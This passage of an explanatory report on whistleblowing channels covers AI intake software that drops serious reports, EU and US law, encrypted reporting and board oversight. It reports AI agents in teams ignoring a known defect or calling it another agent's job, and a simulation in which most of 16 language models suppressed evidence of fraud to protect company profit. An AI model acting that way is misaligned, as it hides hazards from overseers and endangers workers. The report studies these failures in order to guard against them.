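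On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Some ignored the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some said it was another agent's job. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task, though the 16% could be due to chance.

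Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager agent write a safety specification for all the agents.

These teams wrote software and consulting proposals and did not handle complaints, and all the models came from Anthropic. But they divided the work much as an automated intake system does. An agent that summarizes the technician's message could notice the interlock but leave it to the agent that sets priorities, and that agent might see only the summary.

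### Error, workload and silence

The same trace can have very different causes, of which ordinary error is the best documented. In many cases in the medical tests, software misjudged serious information without anyone intending it to. Tripadvisor's summaries are probably an example from a public product. Software can also err in the other direction, as the over-reporting in *PSEBench* shows.

An organization can also tune its software to reduce work or close cases quickly. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* reports that Meta did this in content moderation, where it began closing some user reports automatically in early 2020 to lighten its reviewers' workload. Users filed six reports about an Instagram post that made false claims about history. Meta's systems found no violation or closed the case automatically for four of the reports.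 Human reviewers judged the other two and also found no violation, so more human review might not have changed the outcome. Meta's automation later closed a user's appeal as well. Wells Fargo's monitoring thresholds had a similar effect.

A compliance officer who is tired of false alarms may reasonably ask the vendor to reduce them, and the vendor may raise the score that a report needs before a person sees it. That change will probably hide some true warnings too. Choosing a model by its overall accuracy can have a similar effect. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of under-triage, at 5.3%, but a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it because it was not among the best models on the main accuracy measure.

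The most worrying possibility is a system that works against the reporter. An operator could tell the software to treat complaints about production targets as out of scope, or a model's own goals could lead it to protect the company. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a simulation in which most of 16 language models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm for the sake of company profit, though some behaved properly. This makes the fear reasonable but is little evidence of how often it would happen in a real channel. There is better evidence of people preferring silence, such as the allegations about Wells Fargo's memo to its board.

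The pattern of lost reports may help an investigator tell these causes apart. Ordinary errors should affect complaints about all managers roughly equally. If the cause is workload tuning, closures should jump after someone changes a setting or whenever the queue grows. If complaints about one manager or topic are lost more often than equally serious complaints about others, an investigator should look for an instruction to suppress them. But a biased model could produce the same pattern by accident, and an operator who controls the software may also control its logs.

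### Reports about the software itself

If the technician also reports that the hotline's software closed her message, the software would be handling a complaint about itself. Even if the model has no goals of its own, the vendor wants to keep the customer, and the manager who bought the product wants it to look successful. A company would not let a compliance officer decide a complaint against themselves, and it should likewise not let the software close, summarize or route any report about itself.

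The conflict also arises when a report concerns another product built on the same model as the intake software. If that model controls a machine, the flaw that made the machine dangerous could also make the intake software underrate the danger. A customer might not know about the conflict if the hotline vendor does not name its AI supplier.

This problem is most acute at AI companies, where the model an employee is concerned about may be the first to read the report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) considers a central office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole industry. Such an office would be independent of the company's managers, but part of the conflict would remain if it used the same model for intake.

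### The yearly chance of missing a serious report

Suppose a company receives 300 reports a year, 3 of them serious, and its software leaves 180 of the 300 unread by people. If each serious report has a 20% chance of being among those 180, the software is a fairly good filter, because choosing the 180 at random would raise that chance to 60%.

On average, the software would wrongly hold back 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 serious reports a year. Measured against all 300 reports, this is an error rate of only 0.2%. But if the errors are independent, the chance that people read all three serious reports is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance of missing at least one is therefore:

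1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%

Over five years it would be about 96%. The 20% is an assumption, and the medical results give an idea of how much depends on it:

| Share of serious reports missed | Medical result with a similar rate | Yearly chance of missing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | GPT-5.2 with explicit rules, in *ALLMTS* | 6% |
| 8% | ChatGPT-5.5 on high-risk breathing problems | 22% |
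| 20% | None (the assumption used here) | 49% |
| 52% | ChatGPT Health on emergencies, in Ramaswamy and colleagues | 89% |

The comparison is loose because someone may still read a report that was given too low a priority. The three errors also may not be independent. If the warnings are very similar, the software might miss all of them or none. The chance of a miss in a given year would then be only 20%, but a miss would mean losing all three warnings.

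A second channel can reduce the risk if it receives the same reports, for example when people who get no reply from the first channel try the second. If the second channel also misses 20% of serious reports, and fails independently of the first, both will miss the same serious report 4% of the time. The chance of losing at least one of three serious reports in a year then falls to 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%.

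Two channels that use the same model will probably not fail independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when institutions all use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated. MIT found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time when it processed the same incident repeatedly. Sending the technician's message through the same model again would probably produce the same mistake, so the second channel may not reduce the 49% at all.

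Different models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by checking whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. One reason for shared errors is that some questions are hard for every model, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can fail together on these even if nothing else connects them.

Suppose three quarters of serious reports are clear, and each channel misses 5% of those. The rest are vague, and each channel misses 65% of them. Each channel then misses 20% overall (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65), but both miss the same report 10.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65²), well above the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

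| Second channel | Chance that it also misses a report the first one missed | Yearly chance of missing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Independent errors | 20% | 12% |
| A different model that finds the same reports hard | 54% | 29% |
| The same model with the same errors | 100% | 49% |

These figures assume that every reporter tries both channels. If only half of those whose first report disappears try again, an independent second channel lowers the yearly chance from 49% to 32% instead of 12%. To try again, the technician would have to know that the other channel exists, realize that nobody had read her first message, and still be willing to risk reporting again.

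## Making sure a person receives the report

A company doesn't have to rely on its software's judgment if a person with authority reads every report first. To find out whether that happens, the company needs to turn the definition of direct human receipt into conditions that someone can check:

| Condition | What the company promises | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient | The web form and the phone greeting name the person who will read the report, and a substitute | Ask a few employees who would read their report |
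| The original words | The recipient reads the text or hears the recording before seeing a summary or score | Ask the recipient for a detail that appears only in the original |
| A time limit | The recipient opens every report within two working days | List the longest waits as well as the average |
| Authority to act | The recipient can stop a machine without asking the managers who run it | Find the written authority and the last time the recipient used it |
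| No conflict of interest | The recipient is not accused, does not work for anyone accused, and is not responsible for the target or budget behind the problem | Compare the report with the organization chart |
| Proof of receipt | Reporters can find out for themselves that the recipient has read their report | Ask past reporters how they knew |

A channel can meet nearly all of these conditions and still fail. At Boeing, Ed Pierson warned a manager who had the power to stop the production line, but that manager also ran the program whose schedule Pierson was complaining about.

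Proof that a person received the report is the hardest condition to meet. Even a reply that restates the danger correctly is weak proof, because a language model can write one. A conversation is better evidence. If the recipient answers their own phone for one announced hour a week, even an anonymous reporter can call and ask what the recipient thought of the report.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, which can be stricter. Its main rules for internal channels are:

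- An impartial person or department must follow up on reports. The same person or department may also receive them.
- The reporter must get an acknowledgement within seven days.
- Within three months of the acknowledgement, the reporter must get feedback, meaning information about what the company has done or plans to do, and why.
- Reporters who want to report orally can ask for a meeting in person, which must take place within a reasonable time.
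- Only authorized staff may learn who the reporter is, unless the reporter explicitly agrees. This also covers details that would let someone work out the reporter's identity, such as the technician's remark that she is the only one on nights.

These rules don't ensure that a person receives each report directly. A company can designate a department instead of naming a person. The directive doesn't define "impartial" or require that the person be able to stop a machine. It also sets no deadline for reading a report. A company could acknowledge the technician's message on day seven and give her feedback three months later, and still meet the deadlines for acknowledgment and feedback.

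The directive may not apply to her report. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, transport safety and nuclear safety. Workplace safety is not on the list, although the directive names it as a possible addition and lets member states add it themselves. A company would still be wise to treat all reports the same way, because nobody can tell which law covers a report until someone has read it.

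### Whether software can satisfy the directive

An automated acknowledgement probably satisfies the seven-day rule, because the directive does not specify who must send it. The text gives little support for the argument that an acknowledgement implies a person has received the report.

It is less clear whether the person responsible may work from an AI summary. On a permissive reading they may, because the rules for companies don't require them to read the original. The rules for public authorities are stricter on one point, requiring staff who receive a report by mistake to forward it "without modification" to the people who handle reports. The stricter reading for companies relies on their duty to follow up diligently. If a summary left out the interlock and someone later lost a hand, the company would struggle to argue that it had been diligent when nobody had read the original four-sentence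 report.

For phone reports, the directive allows a company to keep either a recording, with the caller's consent, or a complete transcript "prepared by the staff members responsible for handling the report". Read literally, this excludes a transcript made by software. On a looser reading, staff have prepared a transcript if they check and correct a machine's draft. The company can avoid the dispute by keeping the recording. If it makes a transcript, it must let the caller check, correct and sign it, which helps catch errors such as a missing "not".

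The sharpest disagreement is about confidentiality. EthicsPortal argues that sending a report to an outside AI company breaks the directive, because the company's engineers, who are not authorized staff, can read the text. But the directive lets outside firms run a reporting channel if they follow the same safeguards, so an AI supplier bound by those safeguards might count as part of the channel. EthicsPortal itself uses an outside hosting company, though a host can store encrypted text without being able to read it, while a language model needs readable text. A company that wants AI features can avoid most of this problem by running the model on its own servers. Otherwise, it should follow EthicsPortal's advice to get the supplier's name in writing, along with a promise of 30 days' notice before any change.

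### What GDPR Article 22 adds

According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawyers used to disagree about whether this was a true prohibition. Mike (2026) writes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that a 2023 ruling settled the question, although exceptions remain.

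That ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a credit agency that calculated scores for banks. The agency argued, in effect, that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court based this on a finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

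The same reasoning could apply to intake. If a compliance officer closes nearly every report that software scores below 20 out of 100, the score may effectively determine the outcome, even though a person formally closes each report.

How far this goes is disputed. EthicsPortal says AI categories, summaries and priorities are exactly what Article 22 is about. Davis and Schwemer, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, also favor a broad reading, in which a "decision" includes a recommendation that leads to a particular outcome. On a narrower reading, the 2023 ruling depended on the bank's almost automatic reliance on the score, so a summary that someone reads alongside the original would not count as a decision. The narrower reading seems to fit the facts of the case better.

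Article 22 also requires a significant effect on the person concerned. If software recommends suspending the foreman and the company does so without further thought, the effect on him is obvious. If software closes the technician's report, the main effect is on whoever next reaches into the machine, and the effect on the technician herself may not be significant enough. Article 22 may therefore protect the foreman from a false accusation more reliably than it protects his crew from the hazard.

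The EU is revising the GDPR. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but makes one exception easier to use. Companies may already automate a decision when that is necessary for a contract, and the text clarifies that this exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package in October. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so companies should plan to comply with the existing Article 22.

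### Encryption that only the recipients can open

A company can go beyond the law by making it technically difficult for software to read a report before the recipient does. GlobaLeaks, a free program for running reporting sites, is one way to do this. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* describes the process:

1. Each recipient chooses a password when they first log in. The server then creates two keys for them, a public key that locks data and a private key that unlocks it. The password protects the private key.
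2. When the technician submits her report, the server creates a new pair of keys for that report and uses them to encrypt the text and attachments.
3. The server makes a copy of the report's private key for each recipient and locks it with that recipient's public key. Any one of them can then open the report without the others.
4. The technician gets a random 16-digit receipt, which she uses to return and read replies. GlobaLeaks' *Application Security* says the format resembles a phone number, which makes the receipt easier to hide.

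Once the server has encrypted and stored the report, software without a recipient's key can't summarize, score or rewrite it. The protection is probably weaker when the report arrives, because someone who controlled the server could copy the text before it was encrypted.

GlobaLeaks has an optional key escrow feature that lets administrators into other users' accounts. GlobaLeaks recommends it for organizations that worry about lost passwords, but advises against it if only the recipients should have access. A company with two recipients can reasonably leave it off, since one can still open the reports if the other loses their password. Substitute recipients need to log in once before reports arrive, because GlobaLeaks can't encrypt reports for people who have no keys.

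The main drawbacks are the need for hosting and maintenance and the loss of some useful automation. Software can't look for similar cases across reports it can't read, so the company would have to do that after the recipients open them.

News organizations use SecureDrop, a stricter system, to receive documents from anonymous sources. Sources connect through Tor, a network that conceals their location. In the traditional set-up, journalists open the files on a computer that runs the Tails operating system and has no internet connection. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* lists the security of Tor and Tails among its assumptions. The offline computer makes it awkward to paste a document into a chatbot. However, the company has to pay for dedicated equipment and train staff, and reading takes longer. The technician would also need to avoid using Tor on her employer's network, where it might attract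 attention. A company could consider such a system for accusations against its top executives, but for a report about a switched-off interlock, the delay probably matters more than the extra secrecy.

Neither system makes a recipient act on a report. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* includes good faith in its definition of a recipient. Encryption also doesn't prevent someone from deleting a report they can't read.

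### A second recipient and a running count

If a second person gets their own copy of a report, no single recipient can bury it unnoticed. The two should work in different departments and report to different people. A second reading would raise the invented company's yearly reading cost from $10,000 to $20,000. It also means that one more person may learn the reporter's identity. Each recipient may assume that the other is dealing with the problem, so one of them has to be responsible for the first response.

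A running count can reveal reports that never reached either of them. GlobaLeaks' random receipts are no use for this, because nobody can see a gap in a series of random numbers. The company needs to number reports in order as well:

1. The system gives each reporter the next number when the report arrives.
2. Each recipient keeps their own list of the numbers they have read.
3. Once a month, they compare their lists with the numbers issued. If the system issued 61 to 85 and nobody has read 73, they look for 73.
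4. The company publishes the numbers that a person has read, without any other details.

If a faulty system left number 73 out of its own record, the recipients would see nothing missing. But the technician, who was given that number, could see that it wasn't on the published list and complain through another route. The count takes perhaps an hour a month. It can't detect a call that ended before the system issued a number, and it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the reports.

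### Phone lines and ombudspersons

On a human-answered phone line, the caller knows that a person has heard them. But that person is usually an operator with no authority over the factory, and the company often receives the operator's paraphrase. The named recipient hears the report directly only if they also listen to the recording or call the reporter back.

If the invented company ran such a line alone, keeping one operator on duty day and night would take 8,760 hours a year. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost $262,800 for about 75 calls, or roughly $3,500 a call. Sharing an outside service with other companies makes more sense. FaceUp, for example, offers human operators as well as its AI hotline, according to EthicsPortal.

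An ombudsperson can take time to discuss whether and how to report, which a hotline operator usually can't. The technician could ask what would happen to her name before giving any details of the interlock. Many corporate ombudspersons work informally and keep few records. They often can't order an investigation, and telling them something may not count as formally notifying the company, so the technician should ask whether the conversation is a report or only advice. A full-time ombudsperson working 1,600 hours at $100 an hour would cost $160,000 a year. That is hard to justify for 300 reports alone but more reasonable if the ombudsperson also settles workplace disputes.

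### How NASA's readers handle 100,000 reports a year

NASA runs the best-known service in which trained people read every report. The service began after an airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington in December 1974 because the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

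Pilots, mechanics, controllers and others report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System instead of to their employer or the FAA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter with questions. They group reports about the same event into one record. After the analysis, NASA returns the top part of the form, which has the reporter's name, as proof of submission. It then destroys the original to protect the reporter's identity.

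If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to someone able to fix it, but it can't order the fix. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X". From 2014 through 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports.

The analysts don't always see everything the reporter wrote. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which 107,100 (85%) come from airlines that pass on selected fields from their own reporting systems. For these reports, the airline's form and software determine what NASA can read.

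The service is cheap per report because it is so large:

| Program | Expected reports a year | Approximate contract cost | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 126,000 | $3 million | $24 |
| Railroads | 4,000 | $3 million | $750 |

The aviation figure is less than the $33 that the hypothetical company would spend on a 20-minute reading, but the analysts must spend less than 20 minutes on each report. Labor accounts for $2.84 million of the contract, which at $100 an hour would pay for less than seven minutes per reading even if all of it went to the two screenings. The railroad figure suggests that a small company couldn't afford to copy the service alone, though companies in one industry could share it.

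NASA may automate more of its report processing. When it asked for public comments in 2025, one person recommended using language models to summarize reports. Another warned that automation would harm safety if it couldn't guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it was considering adaptive questions and better processing techniques, if resources allowed.

### Where a report can still get lost

A recipient who opens an encrypted report can paste it into an AI tool instead of reading it. The company is then relying on a summary again, and an outside company may have the text. A ban alone will probably fail if people are busy. It would help to provide an approved AI tool inside the reporting system that becomes available only after the recipient writes a sentence about the main danger. A recipient could still use another AI tool to write that sentence, but for a message as short as the technician's,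 this would take longer than reading it.

Emailing the report to a senior manager is also risky, because an AI or human assistant may file it under "low priority" or reduce it to one line. The email should contain only a link, so that nobody can judge the report without logging in. If the recipient has not opened the report after two working days, the system should text the second recipient and the substitute.

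Readers can also become overloaded. At the invented company, a sixfold increase like Boeing's in early 2024 would mean 150 reports a month instead of 25, and 50 hours of reading. A manager with five hours a week can read about 65 of them, leaving about 85 unread each month. The company should name and train additional readers before an accident, since it will have little time to do so afterwards.

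Even a manageable workload can dull a reader's attention. The invented company's recipient will see a serious warning only about every four months, after reading roughly 100 less serious reports. A second reader helps, and the company can plant test reports to check whether both are still paying attention.

None of this stops a recipient who understands a report and chooses to bury it. In 2012, an employee addressed a letter about Wells Fargo's sales goals to executives who had the power to change them. The directive offers limited help, because its definition of follow-up includes closing the case. The company can at least require a written reason for every closure and the agreement of both recipients before closing a safety report. Two people would then have to sign off on burying a safety report, instead of one person simply not acting on it. They could still agree to bury it, especially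 if both depend on the same boss for their pay.

### A design for the invented company

The first recipient is the chief compliance officer, who has written authority from the company to stop any machine for 24 hours while someone inspects it. The second is the head of internal audit, who reports to the board's audit committee. Each has a substitute. The web form shows all four names and lets the reporter exclude any of them, in case one has a conflict of interest that the company doesn't know about.

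Reports then follow these steps:

1. The reporter writes on the web form or calls an outside line with human operators. The operators record calls if the caller agrees, and otherwise let the caller check the notes. They also phone the first recipient at once about any immediate danger.
2. The system encrypts the original for both recipients, with key escrow off, and gives the reporter a private receipt and a running number. The automated acknowledgement says that no person has read the report yet, and gives the date by which someone will.
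3. The first recipient reads or hears the original within two working days and the second within five. Software may show a summary or suggest similar cases only after that.
4. The first recipient writes to the reporter within three working days of the report's arrival, describes the danger as they understand it and asks for corrections.
5. The first recipient chooses the investigator. Both recipients must agree before anyone closes a safety report.
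6. The recipients compare their counts every month and publish the numbers they have read. The first recipient also answers their own phone for one hour a week.

The staff time is modest:

| Task | Hours a year | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First recipient reads 300 reports | 100 | $10,000 |
| Second recipient reads 300 reports | 100 | $10,000 |
| Personal replies, 10 minutes each | 50 | $5,000 |
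| Weekly phone hour, 48 weeks | 48 | $4,800 |
| Monthly count | 12 | $1,200 |
| Total | 310 | $31,000 |

That is about $1.55 per employee, before hosting, the outside phone line and any investigations.

Suppose the technician submits her message at the end of a night shift. The chief compliance officer opens it the next morning and sees the danger. Stopping only line 4 could identify her, so the officer orders a check of the interlocks on every line and doesn't forward her text to the plant. The officer also writes back to ask how often people reach into the machine. Two days later the head of internal audit reads the message and notices that nobody is investigating the production target, so the case stays open after the interlock is back on.

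The design is weakest if the chief executive set that target and wants to keep it. The chief compliance officer can stop a machine for a day but can't change the target, and the head of internal audit would have to take the matter to the board.

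## Giving employees a direct line to the board

If the technician's chief executive set the production target, only the board of directors can overrule it from inside the company. Directors usually learn about the factory from the executives they supervise, so they need another source for warnings about those executives. US law requires listed companies to provide one, but only for complaints about accounting.

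### What section 301 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301, which the Journal of Accountancy (2010) quotes, requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must also be able to raise concerns about accounting or auditing with the committee confidentially and anonymously.

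The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put this into effect in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* bars stock exchanges from listing companies that don't comply, but lets each committee choose its own procedures. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, also requires committee members to be independent and lets them hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. The people responsible for accounting complaints therefore don't work for the chief executive and can pay for their own investigation.

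The technician's report falls outside all this, because a switched-off interlock is not an accounting matter. It might become one if someone lost a hand and the company hid the cost from investors, but by then it would be too late to prevent the injury. A company can close this gap voluntarily by adding safety to the audit committee's written duties, or by giving a separate safety committee the same powers.

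The rule also doesn't require directors to read the complaints, so a committee can approve a procedure in which the compliance office receives every complaint and sends the directors a quarterly table. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) notes that neither the act nor the rules specify what a committee should do with a complaint. Wells Fargo's board regularly received complaint figures, according to the OCC, but the sales goals remained in place.

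### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and to respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching it, but they have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

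The leading recent case concerns Blue Bell Creameries, one of the country's largest ice cream makers. A listeria outbreak in early 2015 killed three people, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder then sued the directors. According to the complaint, as summarized in Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, no board committee monitored food safety, the board set aside no regular meeting time for it, and nobody required managers to send the directors safety reports.

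In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a case against Blue Bell's directors that a lower court had dismissed. The defendants had argued that Blue Bell followed food safety regulations, but the judges held that nominal compliance did not imply that the board had its own monitoring system, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the court decided only that the case could continue, not whether the directors had failed in their duty.

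In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders had sued over the two 737 MAX crashes, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their oversight claim against the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers decided for themselves what to tell directors about it.

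Boeing also had no internal system for whistleblowers to bring safety concerns to the board, and the court thought this made the lack of monitoring worse. Managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors. Ed Pierson, for example, had to write to the board himself.

This ruling also came before any trial, and the directors settled later that year for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the shareholders' allegations were true. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing agreed to set up an ombudsperson program for employees who do work on the FAA's behalf.

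Neither case requires a board to read employees' reports. Jones Day did not consider *Marchand* a major change in the law, and directors who discuss a safety dashboard every quarter would probably satisfy the courts without seeing the technician's message. Delaware law therefore gives a board a reason to have some system, but it is a poor guide to building a good one.

A director who reads about the interlock and does nothing is easier to sue than one who never heard of it, so some directors may worry that reading reports increases their legal risk. But since *Marchand* and the Boeing ruling, having no way to hear about it is also risky. A director who reads the report and orders an inspection has a much better defense than one who ignores it or has no way to receive it. Executives also have a reason to pass warnings on, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that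 officers owe a similar duty within their own areas.

### Whether directors believe anonymous reports

Getting a report to directors achieves little if they discount it. In 2011 James Hunton and Jacob Rose published an experiment in which experienced audit committee members judged an invented allegation. Some learned that the report came through an anonymous channel, and others that the whistleblower had given a name. They found the anonymous allegation less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. They reacted similarly when an allegation threatened directors' own reputations.

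This experiment should carry very little weight in planning a channel unless other researchers repeat it with data they can show. In 2014 Bentley University, where Hunton had been a professor, concluded that he had fabricated data for two other papers, and journals later retracted more than 30 of his articles. The university did not implicate his co-authors.

The effect is still plausible, and some discounting would be reasonable, because investigators often can't ask an anonymous reporter for missing details. But at a typical organization, a board that discounted anonymous reports would be discounting more than half of all employee reports. A company can easily guard against this by hiding the name field when directors first read a report, so they can't tell whether it's anonymous. It can also compare the hours investigators spend on anonymous and named reports of similar seriousness.

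### What California requires of AI developers

One recent law does require companies to send safety reports to directors. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in September 2025, applies its internal-channel rules to "large frontier developers". These are, roughly, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026 they have had to provide:

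- a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously
- a monthly update to the reporter on the investigation and on what the company has done
- a report to officers and directors at least once a quarter, containing the disclosures and the company's responses

The law makes an exception to the quarterly sharing for an accused officer or director. It also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report to certain recipients.

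The monthly update is stricter than the EU's whistleblower directive, which allows three months for feedback. The rule about directors is also unusually strong, because it requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses". Read literally, directors get the reports themselves rather than a count of them. But the law doesn't include the words "in full", so a company might argue that a summary is enough. A board that wants the originals should ask for them in writing.

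Sharing reports once a quarter is slow for an urgent danger. A report that arrives at a random moment would wait about six and a half weeks on average, and up to three months. The exception for accused executives is also weak, because the duty to share "shall not apply" to the accused person, but the company is still allowed to show them the report. The accused person's subordinates and close colleagues can still receive it too.

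SB 53 doesn't specify who must first receive a report, or require that it be a person. A company could have a language model take the disclosure, write the monthly updates and compile the quarterly file. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million covers failures such as not publishing required documents or not reporting an incident, but it doesn't cover failing to run the internal channel. A court can, however, award legal fees to a plaintiff who sues successfully over that failure.

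Critics have focused on how few people the law covers. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators had narrowed this definition in the last weeks before the bill passed. It also argued that the law protects most warnings only after harm has happened, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual injury or damage, but this seems to misread the law. The list of incidents helps define who is covered, while a separate provision covers reports about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees can therefore report a danger before anyone is hurt, though the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in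 damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended its narrow coverage, telling the San Francisco Public Press that broader protection could invite unfair use and expose trade secrets. This argument has some merit for reports to outsiders, but much less for an internal channel, where the information stays within the company. A developer therefore has little reason to exclude any staff or contractors from the channel.

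### Where reports go at the leading AI companies

AI companies' channels are hard to compare because most of the companies publish little about them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, tracks six developers in *AI Companies*. It lists only OpenAI as having made its policy and system public, and none of the six as publishing what happens to reports.

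| Company | Published policy | Who receives a report | Published route to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams | Certain issues may go to the board's audit committee |
| Anthropic | In part | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the company's catastrophic-risk policy | Reports about that officer go to the president |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | No full policy | Not clear for AI safety concerns | As listed companies, they need audit committee procedures for accounting complaints |
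| xAI and Mistral | No full policy | Not clear | Not clear |

OpenAI's employees can report anonymously through its Integrity Line at any hour. OpenAI says that certain issues "may" reach the audit committee, which leaves the choice to the staff who handle the report. OpenAI's published policy (2024) was somewhat firmer. It described a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the committee, but under the heading of alleged misconduct, which may not cover an engineer who thinks a lawful product launch is dangerous. The expanded version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy among the frontier AI companies.

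OpenAI already has directors who could act on such a concern. OpenAI says its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model. But according to the company's announcement, the committee is briefed by company leaders, who also have the most reason to want the release. Sending the committee a copy of every AI safety report would give it a second source.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, employees report through NAVEX's system to the Responsible Scaling Officer, currently Jared Kaplan, and unpublished policies cover other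 kinds of misconduct.

Sending reports about the officer to the president avoids one conflict of interest but leaves another. The president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board, so these reports do reach a director. But she also helps run the company and is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an employee with a concern about him would have good reason to prefer an independent director. Anthropic revises its rules often, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, so employees should check the current procedure before relying on an older description.

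An employee deciding where to send a warning needs to know who will read it. Average policy scores don't show this, so they can't settle which channel is best. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates the newer OpenAI and Anthropic policies, Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three had similar averages for different reasons. Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people it protected and 0 for making its policy accessible, whereas OpenAI scored 3 and 10 on the same measures.

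SB 53 should narrow the differences. Any of these companies that meets the law's size threshold must now show its directors the disclosures that covered employees make through the required process, whatever its published policy says.

### Choosing what directors see

The invented company could give one independent director, such as the chair of the audit committee, a key to its encrypted reporting system, with another independent director as substitute. Three kinds of report should reach this director in the original words, at the same time as they reach the chief compliance officer:

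- reports of a danger to life or health
- reports that accuse a senior executive, or anyone who handles reports
- accounting complaints, which the audit committee already has to deal with

Whoever decides which reports belong on this list can keep one off it, so the web form should let the reporter tick a box to send the director a copy. The technician might not tick it, since nobody has been hurt yet, so the chief compliance officer and the head of internal audit should each be able to add the director too. A report would then fail to reach the director only if none of the three sent it.

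Who opens the mailbox also matters, because at many companies the corporate secretary or the legal department screens letters addressed to the board, and both usually answer to the chief executive. An outside law firm is more independent, unless it depends on the same executives for other work. The simplest safeguard is for the director to log in personally. But a director who knows little about machine guards could underestimate the technician's warning, so the company should let the director consult a safety engineer from outside the plant without asking management first.

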